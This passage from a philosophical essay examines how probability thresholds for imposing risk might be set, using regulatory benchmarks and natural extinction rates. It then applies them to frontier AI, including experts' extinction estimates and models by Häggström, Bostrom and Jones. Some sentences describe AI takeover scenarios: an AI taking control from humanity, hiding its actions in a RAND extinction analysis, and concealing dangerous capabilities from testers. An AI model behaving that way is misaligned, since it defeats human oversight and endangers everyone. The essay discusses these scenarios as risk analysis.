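Without accident statistics, someone has to judge the probability, and experts often disagree. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 paper on public risk assessment, compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had warned against the launch, also without large statistical trials to rely on. The paper argues that such probabilities are often imprecise and disputed, but decision-makers have to use them anyway because doing nothing is also a choice.

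When experts disagree, a threshold needs a rule for combining their estimates. Suppose nine experts put the risk that a project causes a catastrophe at one in a billion, and the tenth puts it at one in 1,000. The average is about one in 10,000, almost entirely because of the tenth expert, whose estimate has no effect on the median of one in a billion. A threshold of one in a million would therefore forbid the project if applied to the average but permit it if applied to the median. Averaging gives more weight to the possibility that the nine share a mistake, but it also lets one badly mistaken expert stop almost any project.

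Kent objects most to letting the people who want to run an experiment choose both the experts and the standard. He proposes that society agree on acceptable limits long before anyone needs them, and that the debate include experts with no stake in the experiment. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work. Neither proposal removes the disagreement, but agreeing beforehand on the unit, the limit and the method of combining estimates would at least stop a laboratory from choosing the ones that let its project pass.

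## Whether any threshold avoids arbitrariness

Even if everyone agreed on the unit for a risk limit and on how to combine the experts' estimates, they would still have to pick the number. Nozick doubted that we can do this well if we start from the probabilities themselves. In a footnote to his discussion of the sliding cutoff, he observed that probability varies continuously from 0 to 1, so any threshold between them is almost bound to look arbitrary.

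Nozick thought that considerations "perpendicular" to probability might place the line better. On the Fahrenheit scale, for example, 212 looks no more special than 211, but water boils at 212 degrees, which is a good reason to draw a line there. A theory of risk would need a similar reason to draw a line at a particular probability. Alternatively, a theory could judge risky acts by standards that don't follow the probability scale, and might then forbid one act while permitting another with a higher expected harm. He wrote in 1974 that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory theory of either type.

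The charge of arbitrariness combines several complaints, and a good answer to one may not answer the others. Tarsney gives the example of a man who may have promised to help a friend. On a threshold view, going out instead might be permissible if the probability that he promised is 0.27 but strictly prohibited if it is 0.28. Critics ask why an act's status should change so abruptly at any point, why that point is at one number rather than another, and how anyone could find out where it is.

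### Blurred edges

Many real distinctions have no exact boundary. Nobody can name the day on which a child becomes an adult, but a toddler is a child and a forty-year-old isn't. A defender of thresholds can say the same about risk. Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers is clearly above the threshold, making toast is clearly below it, and some risks in between are neither definitely above nor definitely below. On this view, there is no abrupt change between 0.27 and 0.28, and nobody can find the exact threshold because none exists.

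But vagueness doesn't explain why the blurred range lies where it does. For a word like "child", usage roughly settles where the range lies. For risk, our firm judgements about roulette and driving leave a gap whose highest probability is nearly four billion times its lowest. If the whole gap is blurred, the threshold decides hardly any of the cases that people argue about.

A vague threshold is also uncomfortable when a lot depends on it. If Huemer's absolutist faced a borderline risk, there would be no fact about whether saving a million people could justify taking it.

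Absolutists can avoid the abrupt change in another way. Suppose the Stanford Encyclopedia's absolutist, who gives killing an innocent person a value of −1,000, values saving n lives at 100 × n/(n + 1). An act with a 5 percent risk of killing someone must then save at least one life to be justified. The required number rises to nine at 9 percent, 99 at 9.9 percent, and 999 at 9.99 percent. No number is enough at 10 percent, but the change is not abrupt, because the required number grows without limit as the risk approaches 10 percent. This is a good answer to the complaint about abruptness, but the 10 percent threshold still depends on the values 100 and 1,000, which somebody had to choose.

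Neither reply helps much with a chain of cases that Tarsney uses against absolutism. An agent may surely run a 1 percent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten people. If so, a thousand agents may each do this, with different people at risk, and one agent may do it a thousand times in her life. She may also take all thousand risks at once, by pressing a thousand buttons together or a master button that has the same effect. Then she may press the master button even if the separate buttons don't exist, even if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, and even if she knows who they are. She may therefore knowingly kill ten innocent people to save 10,000, which absolutists deny.

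This chain has only seven steps, and each changes something different, so an absolutist ought to be able to say which change matters. That is harder to ask about a heap of sand taken apart grain by grain, where plausibly no single grain makes the difference. Tarsney would stop where the separate buttons disappear, but only because he finds the other stopping points even less plausible.

### A number chosen like a speed limit

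There are good reasons not to set the speed limit on a residential street at 5 or 70 miles an hour, but hardly any for preferring 30 to 29. The council still has to choose an exact limit, because drivers need to know what to expect of each other and the police need something to enforce. It picks a round number, which nobody pretends is special, and posts it on a sign so that everyone can find out what it is.

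Britain's safety regulators describe their limits in much the same way. According to HSE, the boundaries between unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risks come from deliberation and negotiation, and reflect what the people involved value and what is practicable. HSE calls its figures guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks. It also accepts that expectations change, and that a society may tolerate a risk in war that it would not in peace. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, bases its guidance on this framework.

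A convention can more plausibly set a legal threshold than a moral one. Shooter wrongs Target whether or not their country has adopted a limit on risk. If a moral threshold existed only where a society had chosen one, the first person ever to play Russian roulette on a sleeper might have infringed no right. The problem is especially serious for Nozick, who wanted to know what rights people have before there is any government. He saw that a society might allow trains but forbid compulsory Russian roulette, even with enough chambers to make it no more dangerous than trains, because trains are more valuable. But without a government, nobody is entitled to make that decision for everyone else.

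A defender can reply that morality sets outer limits and each society may choose a threshold within them. Ordinary Russian roulette is then wrong everywhere, but whether a factory may impose a risk of one in 10,000 or only one in 100,000 depends on the local rule. A company that breaks the rule wrongs the people who relied on it, just as someone who drives on the left wrongs other drivers in a country where people drive on the right. This seems correct for many industrial risks. But the outer limits still need a basis, and some risks cross borders. If a factory's smoke drifts from a country with a limit of one in 10,000 into a country with a limit of one in a million, neither country's choice settles what the factory owes the people downwind.

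### Deriving a threshold of one half

Tarsney tries to derive a threshold rather than choose one. In his example, he has a ticket to a big game this afternoon but vaguely remembers promising to help his friend Petunia paint her house, and he cannot reach her. He assumes that keeping promises is an absolute duty, so he assigns a value of +∞ to keeping the promise and −∞ to breaking it. If he made no promise, the game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5.

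His argument uses a principle called stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket has the same chance of paying at least $1 and a greater chance of paying $2, so choosing the first would be hard to justify, even though the first ticket pays more if the coin lands heads.

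Let p be the probability that he made the promise. The table gives each option's chance of reaching each level of value.

| | Worth at least 5 | Worth at least 20 | Worth +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 1 | p | p |
| Going to the game | 1 − p | 1 − p | 0 |

If p is above 0, painting is more likely than the game to be worth at least 5 and more likely to be worth +∞. It is at least as likely as the game to be worth at least 20 only if p ≥ 1 − p, which means p ≥ 0.5. If p is that high, painting dominates the game, and he ought not to go to the game.

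This derivation passes Nozick's test because the number comes from a general principle of choice and would stay the same if the game were worth 200, or if keeping and breaking the promise had very large finite values. The number also has a precedent in Catholic moral theology, where the doctrine of probabiliorism permitted a morally risky act only if it was more likely than not to be innocent.

The threshold falls if he might not enjoy the game. If his team has a one-in-three chance of losing, and watching it lose would be worth −10, the threshold is 0.4. More generally, if q is the chance that the game would be worth 20, assuming he made no promise, the threshold is q/(1 + q). The threshold would be as low as one in a million only if the game had about a one-in-a-million chance of being worth seeing.

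The argument is less successful when the safe option fulfils no duty. Suppose Shooter values her game at 20 and a quiet evening at 5, and killing Target has a value of −∞. A quiet evening has no chance of being worth 20, but the game has a chance of 1 − p. The evening therefore dominates only if p is 1, so the argument doesn't rule out playing with a revolver that has bullets in five of its six chambers.

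We could say that fulfilling her duty not to kill Target is worth +∞ to Shooter. She is certain to fulfil it if she stays in, and has a 1 − p chance of fulfilling it if she plays, where p is the chance that the gun fires. Staying in therefore dominates playing at any p above 0. By the same reasoning, making toast would be wrong, because it also carries some chance of killing someone.

To get 0.5 again, staying in must be worth +∞ if the gun would have fired and 5 if it wouldn't. Tarsney's model may allow this, since it assigns +∞ to obligatory acts, and leaving the trigger alone is arguably obligatory only if pulling it would kill. But it is odd for staying in to become infinitely valuable because of the position of a bullet that nobody checks. The resulting threshold would also rule out roulette with three bullets but not with two.

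Tarsney mentions a way to get lower thresholds even if the safe option fulfils no duty. He supposes that the agent is also uncertain about some background value that is added to every option alike, such as how much good there is elsewhere in the world. Suppose this value follows a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical peak whose tails thin out exponentially, with scale b. Staying in then dominates the game once p reaches

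1 − e^(−15/b)

where 15 is the extra value of the thrill. If b is 1,000, the threshold is about 1.5 percent, and if b is a million, it is about one in 67,000. With enough uncertainty, the threshold can be as low as we like. But it now depends on how unsure Shooter is about things that have nothing to do with Target, and it is hard to see why Target's protection should depend on that.

Tarsney agrees that a threshold of 0.5 is implausible for killing. A judge who may be about to punish an innocent person should not stop worrying just because the probability of innocence is only 0.49. He presents 0.5 as the least that deontologists must accept and leaves them free to argue for stricter thresholds on other grounds. But he admits that if graver wrongs require stricter thresholds, deontologists face pressure to adopt an expected-value view like Lazar's. His argument gives a reason not to set any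 threshold above one half, but that limit isn't enough to condemn ordinary Russian roulette.

### Fractions of the natural background

Regulators have more often looked for a benchmark in existing risks. In *Science and Its Limits*, the physicist Weinberg argued that natural radiation cannot be very harmful, because everyone has always been exposed to it and humanity has survived. He concluded that a comparatively small additional exposure should be acceptable, especially as nobody could ever detect its effects. His co-author Howard Adler (not the Adler who wrote about de minimis tests) suggested a limit equal to the standard deviation of the natural level, which is about 20 percent of the average, or 20 millirems a year. For natural carcinogens such as arsenic, the Swedish scientist Westermark suggested a limit of 10 percent of the background level.

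The standard deviation is the better of these benchmarks, because it measures a variation that people already live with. Hardly anyone considers natural radiation when choosing a home. But half a standard deviation would have served as well, and Weinberg himself calls any such level "somewhat arbitrary". Humanity's survival also doesn't show that the background is harmless. An older British estimate puts the risk of fatal cancer at 5 in 100,000 for each millisievert of radiation (100 millirems). At that rate, 20 millirems a year for 70 years would kill about one person in 1,400, which is 700 times the FDA's one-in-a-million cutoff.

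The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, chose a much smaller fraction. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* covers the history of its 1986 policy, which begins with the goal that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health. To make this measurable, the commission said that an average person living within a mile of a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident of at most 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. A similar limit applies to cancer deaths within ten miles. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the limit for prompt deaths is one in 2 million a year.

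Many people in the industry had wanted 1 percent, but the commission chose 0.1 percent because it was low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry. It added that a larger risk would not necessarily be significant. The commission therefore identified some risks as small enough, but did not set the point at which risks become too large.

Other proposals from the same period show how much a threshold depends on the choice of benchmark. NRC describes an industry group's proposal to limit the annual risk of death to one in 100,000. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute proposed an upper limit of one in 10,000, based on the risks people normally accept in routine living. He also proposed a design target of one in 100 million, a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone. Both benchmarks come from outside the probability scale,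 as Nozick wanted, but the limit and the target differ by a factor of 10,000.

A limit set as a fraction of other risks also changes when those risks change. If a country's roads become much safer, a reactor that hasn't changed may exceed the limit. In a country with more fatal accidents, the same rule allows more dangerous reactors, although people there already face more risk. If a thousand industries each add 0.1 percent, they double the total risk.

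### What people already tolerate

HSE bases its limits partly on what people tolerate. It treats an annual risk of death of one in 1,000 as the most that any large group of workers should face for much of their working lives. If a hazardous activity benefits society as a whole, the limit for the people outside the workforce whom it endangers is one in 10,000. HSE generally regards a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable, because it is very small compared with the background risk of death, which averages about one in 100 a year over a lifetime.

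The limit for workers was roughly the highest risk that large groups in British industry ordinarily accepted, although fishermen and divers faced more. HSE divided that limit by ten for the public, who had less choice and less to gain. Weinberg says that a similar factor of ten in radiation protection is based on tradition and cannot be justified scientifically.

HSE derived its limit for accidents that would kill many people at once from the risk at a single place, Canvey Island on the Thames, which had several large industrial installations near homes. After safety improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk there just tolerable, and HSE used that judgement to set the limit at one in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills at least 50 people. HSE warns that the limit may not apply to very different risks, such as a burst dam.

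These figures at least come from real people's decisions. But people may tolerate a risk because they are poor, badly informed or unable to stop it. A regulator who had used the same method in a Victorian mining district would have allowed far more deaths. Practice can also be much safer than the limit, and HSE says that its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the annual risk of death in British construction was one in 21,438, so it could have risen twentyfold without reaching the limit for workers.

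People's attitudes might provide a benchmark more directly. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon noted that a 56-year-old man ignores the possibility that he will die within 24 hours, which had a probability of about one in 10,000 according to mortality tables of the time. Buffon concluded that anyone may ignore probabilities below that. But the man ignores only one day's risk. At the same rate, his chance of dying within a year would be about 3.5 percent, and he would be foolish to ignore that when making a will.

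Researchers asked members of the public about such limits in 2020. The typical respondent would not spend a moment thinking about a one in 770,000 involuntary lifetime risk of premature death, but would strongly object on ethical grounds to a risk of one in 570. The lower figure is close to the FDA's one in a million. The higher figure is stricter than HSE's limit for the public, which amounts to about one in 125 over 80 years.

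Individual answers varied a lot, and some had little to do with death. One respondent chose one in 35 as the intolerable level because that was the chance of being called on in class without knowing the answer. Even a careful average has a drawback for a theory of rights, because if a company imposes a risk just below the typical limit, it is hard to see why someone whose own limit is lower has lost her right to object.

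Nozick's discussion suggests fear as a benchmark. He thought fear was one reason to prohibit some harmful acts even when the agent would compensate the victim, and he noted that a risk may be too small to frighten anyone. A threshold set where fear begins would be based on something other than probability itself. However, Nozick suspected that people who grew up among frequent dangers might learn to tolerate them, in which case fear would be a shallow basis for a prohibition. A fear threshold would also give no protection to Target, who is asleep and so does not fear the risk.

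### The natural rate of extinction

For risks to all of humanity, the obvious natural benchmark is the chance that nature would wipe us out anyway. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated how high this could be from the time that humans have survived. If the annual rate μ is constant, the chance of surviving for t years is

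e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction had been one in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly not higher than that. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower. For the genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, the rate that gives a one-in-ten chance of survival is one in 870,000 a year.

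As with the RHIC collider, the evidence may be biased because only survivors can examine it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias. In the simplest model, the bias changed the bounds by less than a factor of two. The bias could be severe only if humans had almost no chance of learning to study their past much earlier than they did, which the researchers consider implausible.

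A regulator might propose that no human activity should add more than the natural risk. That limit, one in 870,000 a year, would still allow about 9,200 expected deaths a year among eight billion people. Westermark's limit of 10 percent of the natural risk would reduce this to 920, and the NRC's 0.1 percent, or one in 870 million a year, to about nine. Kent, who started from rules for nuclear waste, arrived at a limit about a million times stricter than the NRC's. Each limit has some basis beyond the probability itself, but a laboratory free to choose among them could justify a risk about a billion times higher than the strictest one allows.

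Another problem with using these bounds as a limit is that they are the highest rates compatible with our survival, and the true rate may be far lower. Geologists count 18 mass extinctions in the last 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. The bounds also do not cover dangers that our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear war, so they provide no evidence that a new technology is safe.

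Even an exact figure for the natural rate would not show that an equal additional risk is acceptable. Smallpox was natural, but nobody may release a disease on the grounds that it would kill fewer people than smallpox did. Someone who imposes a risk must justify it to the people exposed, whereas nobody is responsible for a natural risk. We should usually reduce natural risks when we can do so cheaply, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that this may hold for natural extinction risks too.

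### Views that set no probability threshold

McCarthy's weighing view largely avoids the complaint about abruptness, since a slightly greater risk needs only a slightly greater good to justify it. But the complaint about position applies just as strongly, because nothing in the view explains why the good must be worth, say, ten times the burden rather than eight or twelve.

The size of the burden also depends on the value placed on preventing a death. HSE used about £1 million in 2001, a figure it took from the appraisal of road schemes, and favoured higher values for risks that people particularly dread.

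Smith's account sets a threshold for abnormality instead of probability, so he must say how abnormal a harm has to be before an act infringes no right. The knowledge view does better on Nozick's test, because we need the distinction between knowing something and merely thinking it likely for many purposes besides settling questions about risk, even if that distinction is vague. Views that rely on intention don't use the probability scale, and belong to Nozick's other type of theory.

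The simplest view, that an act is permissible whenever its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, may also be the least arbitrary. Someone must still compare the benefits with the harms, but the break-even point needs no special defence. However, the view permits risking a person's life for entertainment if enough people enjoy it. If a death is as bad as losing $10 million, one round of Russian roulette on a sleeping person has an expected harm of about $1.7 million, so it would be permissible if two million viewers each got a dollar's worth of pleasure from watching.

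## Where frontier AI development falls on each view

Many people who build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, think it could kill everyone. They worry that an AI far more capable than people might pursue goals nobody intended and take control from humanity, or that people might use AI to make devastating weapons. Their probabilities of catastrophe are guesses, but most are far above the risk limits that regulators set for factories and reactors.

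### Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had worked on training AI models there and at OpenAI, and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that two of his colleagues publicly backed parts of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote, speaking for himself, that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that the more senior employees are more worried.

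Critics who suspected marketing say that such warnings raise the companies' valuations and invite regulation that would favour the largest firms, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Coxon, however, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his equity vested, so he gained nothing from a higher share price. Hubinger and Marks still worked there, so the same defence doesn't apply to them.

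People outside Anthropic said similar things. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, called a 10 percent risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate". Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term but gave no number.

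### What the estimates cover

The table lists figures from Nolan, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* and Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

| Who | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction |
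| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | About 20% | AI catastrophe |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | AI catastrophe |
| Typical machine-learning researcher in a 2022 survey | 5% | Extinction or something similarly severe |
| The same survey, asking about loss of control | 10% | Extinction or something similarly severe |
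| Various forecasters | 0–10% | AI causes human extinction by 2100 |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | AI catastrophe |

Each person's risk of death may be lower than some of these probabilities. Amodei's figure may include futures in which people survive but lose control of society. If one in five of his bad outcomes would kill everyone, each person's risk of death would be 5 percent. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel about a catastrophe caused directly by AI that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population. If it killed only slightly more than that, each person's risk would be about a tenth of the catastrophe's probability.

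The survey figures also hide a lot of disagreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task, while the other 62 percent gave a lower chance.

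Some researchers reject such numbers altogether. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part in one of these surveys. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation" because it did not specify how people would die. Hinton himself has said that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

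Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, looked for ways an AI could cause human extinction. They found that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched every warhead, but that engineered pathogens or a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases might kill everyone. The AI would have to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help it, hide what it was doing, and keep running after society collapsed. Vermeer concluded that causing extinction would be very hard but not impossible, and that it could not happen by accident.

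Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Humanity might recover, and this is a reason to lower estimates of extinction risk. It matters less for individual risk, because each person's chance of dying would be almost the same as if nobody survived.

Calling the numbers guesses does not make the risk small. Someone who is 99 percent confident that there is no danger and gives 1 percent weight to Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent should put the risk at one in 1,000. To get below Smith's illustrative threshold of one in 500,000, she would have to give Hubinger's estimate a weight of less than one in 50,000.

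### A taxi at a rising bridge

Häggström argued in August 2025 that AI companies were taking an impermissible risk. In his example, you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, and Häggström thinks AI developers have even more reason for restraint, because nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, and the companies, unlike the driver, have not asked the people they endanger.

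The number of lives matters less here than he suggests. Eight billion people could also benefit from AI, so adding people increases both the possible harm and the possible benefit. The jump is absurd because each passenger would risk her life for five minutes. AI might offer each person alive far more than that, or very little.

Häggström also considers a much smaller risk, a one-in-a-million chance that a new model would kill everyone. That amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. Counting an estimated 10¹⁶ possible future people would raise the average to 10 billion. He doesn't rely on the larger number, since he thinks the deaths of people alive today are reason enough to act. But he doesn't conclude from the 8,000 alone that a one-in-a-million risk should be forbidden, because multiplying tiny probabilities by vast harms leads to the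 problems of Pascal's Mugging.

But he puts the actual risk in double-digit percentages, and thinks developers must convincingly show that it is small before they release a model, rather than others having to prove that it is large. This burden of proof seems right for anyone who wants to impose a risk on strangers, and it matters a great deal when the estimates are guesses. Without it, a company could avoid any threshold by declining to estimate the risk. But it may also turn a low threshold into a ban, because the chance of an error in the safety argument would usually exceed the threshold. Häggström doubts that present tests could meet even a looser standard, since a model capable enough to be dangerous might also be able to hide this from its testers.

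### Two percent, 35 times

In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on AI safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe she would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02". Häggström reports that Aaronson would take this risk because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Aaronson expresses that hope elsewhere in the essay, but his definition of the parameter mentions only knowledge.

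A 2 percent chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 160 million expected deaths. That is a lot to risk for answers, even very good ones, and many of the people who might die don't share Aaronson's curiosity.

Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If every new model has an independent 2 percent chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving n releases is

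0.98ⁿ

which is 50.3 percent after 34 releases and 49.3 percent after 35. Several companies release models every year, so this would not take long. To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2 percent, each release could have a risk of only about one in 1,700.

The releases are probably not independent, because companies build their models in similar ways. Suppose there is an even chance that the usual method is completely safe, and otherwise each release has a 4 percent chance of killing everyone. The first release then has a 2 percent risk, as before, but the chance of surviving all 35 is

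0.5 + 0.5 × 0.96³⁵ ≈ 0.62

In this example, each release without a catastrophe is also evidence that the method is safe. After 35 such releases, the method is 81 percent likely to be safe, and the risk from the next release is down to 0.8 percent.

However, real models also become more capable. If models too weak to take over the world kill nobody, that is little evidence that a model strong enough to do so is safe. The risk could therefore rise with each release even if no earlier release killed anyone, and 2 percent could be too low for the later ones. Häggström's conclusion doesn't require the risks of different releases to be independent, since the total risk over 35 releases is large in both examples.

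### The deaths that AI might prevent

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He thinks Russian roulette is the wrong analogy because about 170,000 people already die every day, and a superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

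(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit is 33 percent.

The 97 percent is a break-even point for life expectancy, and few people value their lives by life expectancy alone. Someone who did would accept a 49 percent chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling her remaining years. Bostrom says few people would take a coin flip on those terms, so his later models give less weight to each additional year.

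Those models also allow for waiting while safety research reduces the danger. In many of them, the best delay is a few months or years, and Bostrom favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. If superintelligence would prevent every death, about 62 million people would die because of a year's delay. A 0.78 percent chance of killing eight billion people has the same expected death toll, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than 0.78 percentage points. Fewer people would die during the delay if less dangerous AI could provide some of the same medicine.

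In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only people alive today. Counting future generations would favour much more caution, because a permanent catastrophe would prevent them from existing, whereas a ten-year delay would hardly affect them. In a discussion of the paper, he said he wouldn't endorse this narrower perspective all things considered, but thought it might be part of a more plausible view.

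In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster economic growth. He supposes that AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. The answer depends on how quickly additional consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value slowly, the highest acceptable risk is 35 percent. On two assumptions under which it loses value faster, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 or 1.9 percent. Even infinite wealth would raise these two figures only to 7.1 and 2.6 percent, because under these assumptions there is a maximum benefit a person can get from consumption.

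Longer lives make much more difference. If AI also halves the death rate, extending life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the cautious limits rise to 29 and 26.5 percent. The case for accepting a risk as high as Hubinger's therefore depends mainly on medicine rather than wealth. It also depends on treating a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones notes that many people would reject this assumption, which could justify lower limits.

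Jones's later work uses the same kind of reasoning to argue for spending on safety. US policymakers value preventing a death at about $10 million, so people should be willing to pay $100,000 each to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (Jones 2025) puts the best level of spending in its main example at 15.8 percent of national income, even if future generations count for nothing. Gilson (2026) reports that the average over 10 million simulations was slightly more than 8 percent, but that in about a third of them the best level was zero, because the danger was negligible or money could do little about it.

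Someone who accepts a 1 percent risk based on Jones's figures can still think that companies act wrongly by taking that risk before they have spent enough on reducing it.

### What each view permits

At 1 percent, every person alive has a one in 100 chance of dying. Spread over ten years, that is about one in 1,000 a year, which is ten times HSE's limit for the public and a thousand times the Dutch limit for new homes near dangerous sites. Hubinger's 10 percent within a decade is a little over 1 percent a year. Adding that to the background risk of death, as HSE estimates it, would roughly double the risk.

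The next table is for a catastrophe that would happen within ten years and kill everyone. It uses the illustrative thresholds from earlier sections, a value of $10 million per life, and Jones's result for the less cautious of his two cautious assumptions.

| View | 10% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | Where the verdict changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De minimis rule with a cutoff of 1 in a million | Risk counts | Risk counts | Risk counts | Risk just counts | 1 in a million |
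| Fixed threshold of 1 in 500,000 | Infringes rights | Infringes rights | Infringes rights | Infringes no right | 1 in 500,000 |
| Dam safety rule, extended to everyone | Above limit | Above limit | Above limit | Above limit | 1 in 800 billion over ten years |
| McCarthy's weighing, with benefits ten times the burden | Needs over $10 million of benefit per person | Needs over $1 million | Needs over $10,000 | Needs over $100 | Depends on the benefit |
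| Jones's model | Permitted only if AI lengthens lives | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | 4.9%, or 29% if AI halves the death rate |
| Ex ante contractualism | Permitted if AI gives some dying patient over a 10% chance of rescue | Same, over 1% | Same, over 1 in 10,000 | Same, over 1 in a million | The patient's chance of rescue |
| Ex post contractualism, using Endörfer's rule | Victims' complaints count in full | Count in full | Count in full | Count in full | 1 in 8 billion |
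| Normic account | Infringes rights unless a catastrophe would need special explanation | Same | Same | Same | At no particular probability |
| Knowledge view | Nobody knows it is safe | Nobody knows it is safe | Unclear | Unclear | At no particular probability |

On a weighing view, benefits can change the verdict because they are weighed against the risk. If AI is worth $100,000 to each person, McCarthy's formula permits a risk of up to one in 1,000. If it is worth $1 million to each person, the limit is one in 100. A fixed threshold compares the probability of harm only with t, so benefits don't affect the result. A risk of one in 100 is 5,000 times the threshold even if AI cures cancer.

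On the threshold view, benefits can help justify an infringement, if infringements can be justified at all. Song would permit a high risk to prevent a disaster. Bostrom could argue that 170,000 deaths a day are a disaster, even though most have familiar causes such as old age. If Song agreed, her exception could admit most of the benefits that the threshold was supposed to exclude. If she required an unusual emergency, people dying of ordinary diseases could ask why their deaths matter less. A strict view on which nothing justifies a risk above t avoids this problem, but it would forbid the launch even if everyone alive had a fatal illness that only AI could cure.

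The row for ex ante contractualism looks odd because that view compares only the strongest individual complaints. A healthy person can object to development because it gives them a 10 percent chance of death, while a dying patient can object to a ban because it takes away a 20 percent chance of rescue. If both have the same number of years to lose, the patient's complaint is stronger, however many healthy people there are. Frick conceded that his theory went too far when it favoured one trapped miner over the safety of 1,000 others, and here a single patient's complaint could outweigh a danger to everyone on Earth.

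Ex post contractualism has a different problem. Endörfer justified his one-in-n rule by arguing that somebody will almost certainly suffer the harm. But everyone would share the same fate in this catastrophe, so a 10 percent risk leaves a 90 percent chance that nobody dies. If victims' complaints count in full only when harm to somebody is nearly certain, they don't count in full even at 10 percent, and the view would be stricter about falling aircraft parts than about human extinction. A defender should keep the rule but drop this justification.

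McCarthy requires anyone who imposes a risk to also be ready to pay compensation, which would be impossible if nobody survived to pay or receive it. Hansson requires a system that gives every exposed person a fair share of the benefits. This is hard to achieve if the people at risk include farmers who never use AI and the profits go to a few companies. The intention view is the easiest for developers to satisfy, since they don't want anyone to die and would remove the risk if they could.

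These verdicts concern AI development as a whole, but each company controls only part of it. If five companies contributed equally to a 10 percent risk, each would impose about 2 percent, still 10,000 times the illustrative threshold. Some companies say that stopping would achieve nothing, or would leave the work to less careful rivals. Coxon attributed this reasoning to Anthropic's staff. On a weighing view, it could justify a company's participation if that participation lowers the total risk. The reasoning is harder to use on a rights view. Someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person can't excuse himself by saying that a more reckless player was waiting outside, unless playing was the only way to keep that player out.

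### Would a catastrophe need explaining?

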